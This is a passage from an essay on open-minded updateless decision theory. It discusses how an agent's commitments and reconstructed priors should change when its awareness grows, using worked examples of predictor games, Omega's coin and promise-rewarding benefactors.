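This reply works if the agent ends up aware of everything relevant, but an opponent can choose which possibilities to mention. Suppose a third type of predictor admires drivers who never back down, so that a policy of daring is worth 20 against this type and swerving is worth −1. If all three types are equally likely, daring is worth (0 − 10 + 20)/3, or about 3.3, and Alice should dare. She would also dare if she had thought only of normal predictors. But if a normal predictor makes her aware of the crazy type and not the third, she swerves. Hearing about one more possibility has made her choice worse, judged by the prior she would have had with full awareness.

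Another commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment destroys its value, and that what matters is how many crazy predictors there actually are. The authors replied that their agent maximizes expected utility by the prior it thinks it should have had. But the commenter has a point about results. If only 2 percent of predictors are crazy, drivers who always dare lose 0.2 per game on average, while an open-minded driver who puts p at 1/2 loses 1.

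Macé and colleagues don't settle when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. They expect it would need at least one of three reasons: staying open-minded takes more computation, it might lead to beliefs or preferences the agent now rejects, or others respond differently to closed-minded agents. The third reason may be common, because a fixed policy is easier to simulate. A benefactor who can't predict what an agent will think of next may prefer to reward one that never reconsiders.

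### Unwelcome facts presented as new possibilities

An agent that may reconsider only when its awareness grows has a motive to conclude that its awareness has grown. Suppose Omega's coin has landed tails, and the agent claims that it had never really considered tails. Under the proposal, a new possibility gets the probability it should have had at time 0. For a fair coin this is one half, so paying is still the better policy.

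The greater danger is that what the agent has just seen influences the probability it chooses. Alice thinks of crazy predictors because a predictor has just dared, and she must then judge how likely she should have considered them before seeing this. People are bad at such judgments, and an agent that wants to avoid a crash also has a reason to misjudge.

It is also unclear what counts as not having conceived of something. Dietrich separates radical unawareness, where the agent couldn't have imagined the thing, from cases where it overlooked the thing or left it aside because thinking about it wasn't worth the effort. If the second kind counts, an agent can partly control when its awareness grows by putting off thoughts that might upset its plans. Steele and Stefánsson answer a related objection to one of their cases, in which a filmgoer realises that the film's language may be easy or hard,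 infers from the cinema owner's simple tastes that it is probably easy, and therefore expects a thriller. A critic could say that she has only drawn a conclusion she should have drawn earlier. They reply that she lacked a concept she needed for the inference, but this leaves only a fine distinction between gaining a new concept and thinking further.

The distinction is even less clear in mathematics, where an agent might first think of a statement while reading its proof. The agent would then need to know what probability it should have given the statement before it had the proof. In replies to comments, the authors concede that nobody knows how to set such priors, and add that this is a problem for every theory that relies on them.

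### More than one reconstructed prior

Macé and colleagues don't say how to form the new prior. They suggest that the agent could have general principles for assigning probabilities to any list of possibilities, such as treating them all alike or favouring simple hypotheses, and reapply them whenever the list grows. They find it slightly more realistic for Alice to ask what sort of evolutionary process could have produced her opponents. These principles can disagree, and even a single principle can give different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. If Alice divides crazy predictors into the reckless and the vengeful and treats all three types alike, p rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Pettigrew concludes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence. If so, two open-minded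 agents with the same history and the same new idea can reasonably differ on whether to keep their commitment.

One commenter thought the proposal would fit well with Meacham's cohesive decision theory. The authors agreed, and suggested reading its initial credences as the ones the agent should have had if it had been more aware, so that they change when its awareness grows. Meacham's later paper on ur-priors lists changing the ur-priors as one of several responses to new theories. Another is to treat the earlier ignorance as an error to be corrected, but this implies that a scientist who knew of two theories was at fault for not having thought of a third. If her ur-priors change instead, she did nothing wrong at either time. Meacham's paper is about belief, however, so the scientist then combines her new ur-priors with all her evidence, whereas an open-minded agent uses the new prior to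 choose its policy without adding the evidence.

This means that a possibility never loses its influence once it is in the prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an agent whose prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent meets Omega on Earth. Paying is worth only half of $4,950, because the prior gives Earth a probability of one half. If the lizards' reward is above $4,950, the agent should refuse to pay, even though it can see that there are no lizards around. An agent that keeps thinking of new possibilities will add many such worlds to its prior.

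Demski's remedy goes further than awareness growth. He considers requiring the agent to update its prior on every fact *eventually*, after a delay long enough for it to benefit from ignoring the fact at first. If Omega came every week to ask for $100 because of the same past coin toss, this agent would pay for a while and then stop. Demski argues that people are still finding out which prior they endorse, so they shouldn't be bound forever by their first attempt. He doesn't claim that rationality demands this eventual updating.

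In the discussion of Demski's post, one commenter suspected that the real task is the philosophical one of working out what priors should be, and that a reasonable prior would give such worlds little weight from the start. Another suggested that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. One of the original authors added that their proposal also lets an agent revise its prior when it changes its mind about the principles for setting priors. That could remove the lizards, but it makes the reconstructed prior depend even more on how far the agent has got in its reflection.

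### An unforeseen benefactor

To see what a general rule for priors would need to cover, suppose the agent in the promise example assigns probability one half to there being one benefactor and one half to there being none. It plans to keep its promises, which it values at +20. Then it thinks of another possible benefactor, a frank one, who dislikes empty gestures and gives 100 to agents disposed to break promises when nobody would find out. Let q be the probability, in the revised prior, that the frank benefactor exists and the original one does not. The agent rules out meeting both.

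Reverse Bayesianism requires "one familiar benefactor" and "none" to remain equally likely, but the result depends on what the agent meant by "none":

| What "none" meant | Keep the promises | Break them | Keep them if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rewards any disposition | 50(1 − q) − 30 | 100q | q is below 2/15 |
| Nobody rewards promise-keeping | 50 − 30 | 100q | q is below 1/5 |

In the first row, the frank benefactor is an expansion and takes probability from both old possibilities. In the second, it is a refinement of "none", so the familiar benefactor's probability stays at one half. If q is 0.15, breaking promises is worth 15 in both cases, while keeping them is worth 12.5 in the first and 20 in the second, so the agent should break them in the first case and keep them in the second. The agent may never have decided whether "none" included the frank benefactor, since it had no reason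 to consider the question.

The rule must also specify q. If the agent treats the three possibilities alike, q is 1/3 and it should break its promises on either reading of "none". Every benefactor also has an imaginable opposite, as Omega has No-mega, and if the rule gave both equal probability, the expected gifts would cancel out and leave only the loss of 30. The rule must therefore explain why some readers are more likely than their opposites. The question about evolution helps here, because people who deal with each other gain from finding and rewarding those who keep their word, and it is hard to see who would gain from rewarding frank promise-breakers. But this explanation uses knowledge of the world, so either the agent must have had that knowledge at time 0, or the rule must let the agent add it to the prior.

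And q shouldn't depend on how the idea arose. The agent might think of frank benefactors on its own, read about them in a novel or hear of them from someone who hopes it will break a promise.

Even with a settled prior, what the agent does can depend on when it thinks of a new possibility. Suppose, on the second reading of "none", that q is 0.3, that familiar benefactors reward only agents that keep all three promises, and that frank ones reward any agent that breaks at least one. An agent that thinks of frank benefactors at the outset should break all its promises, since that is worth 30 and keeping them is worth 20. If it has already kept two, it should keep the third, because keeping it is still worth 20 in total, while breaking it is worth only 30 − 20 = 10 after subtracting the cost of the two it kept.
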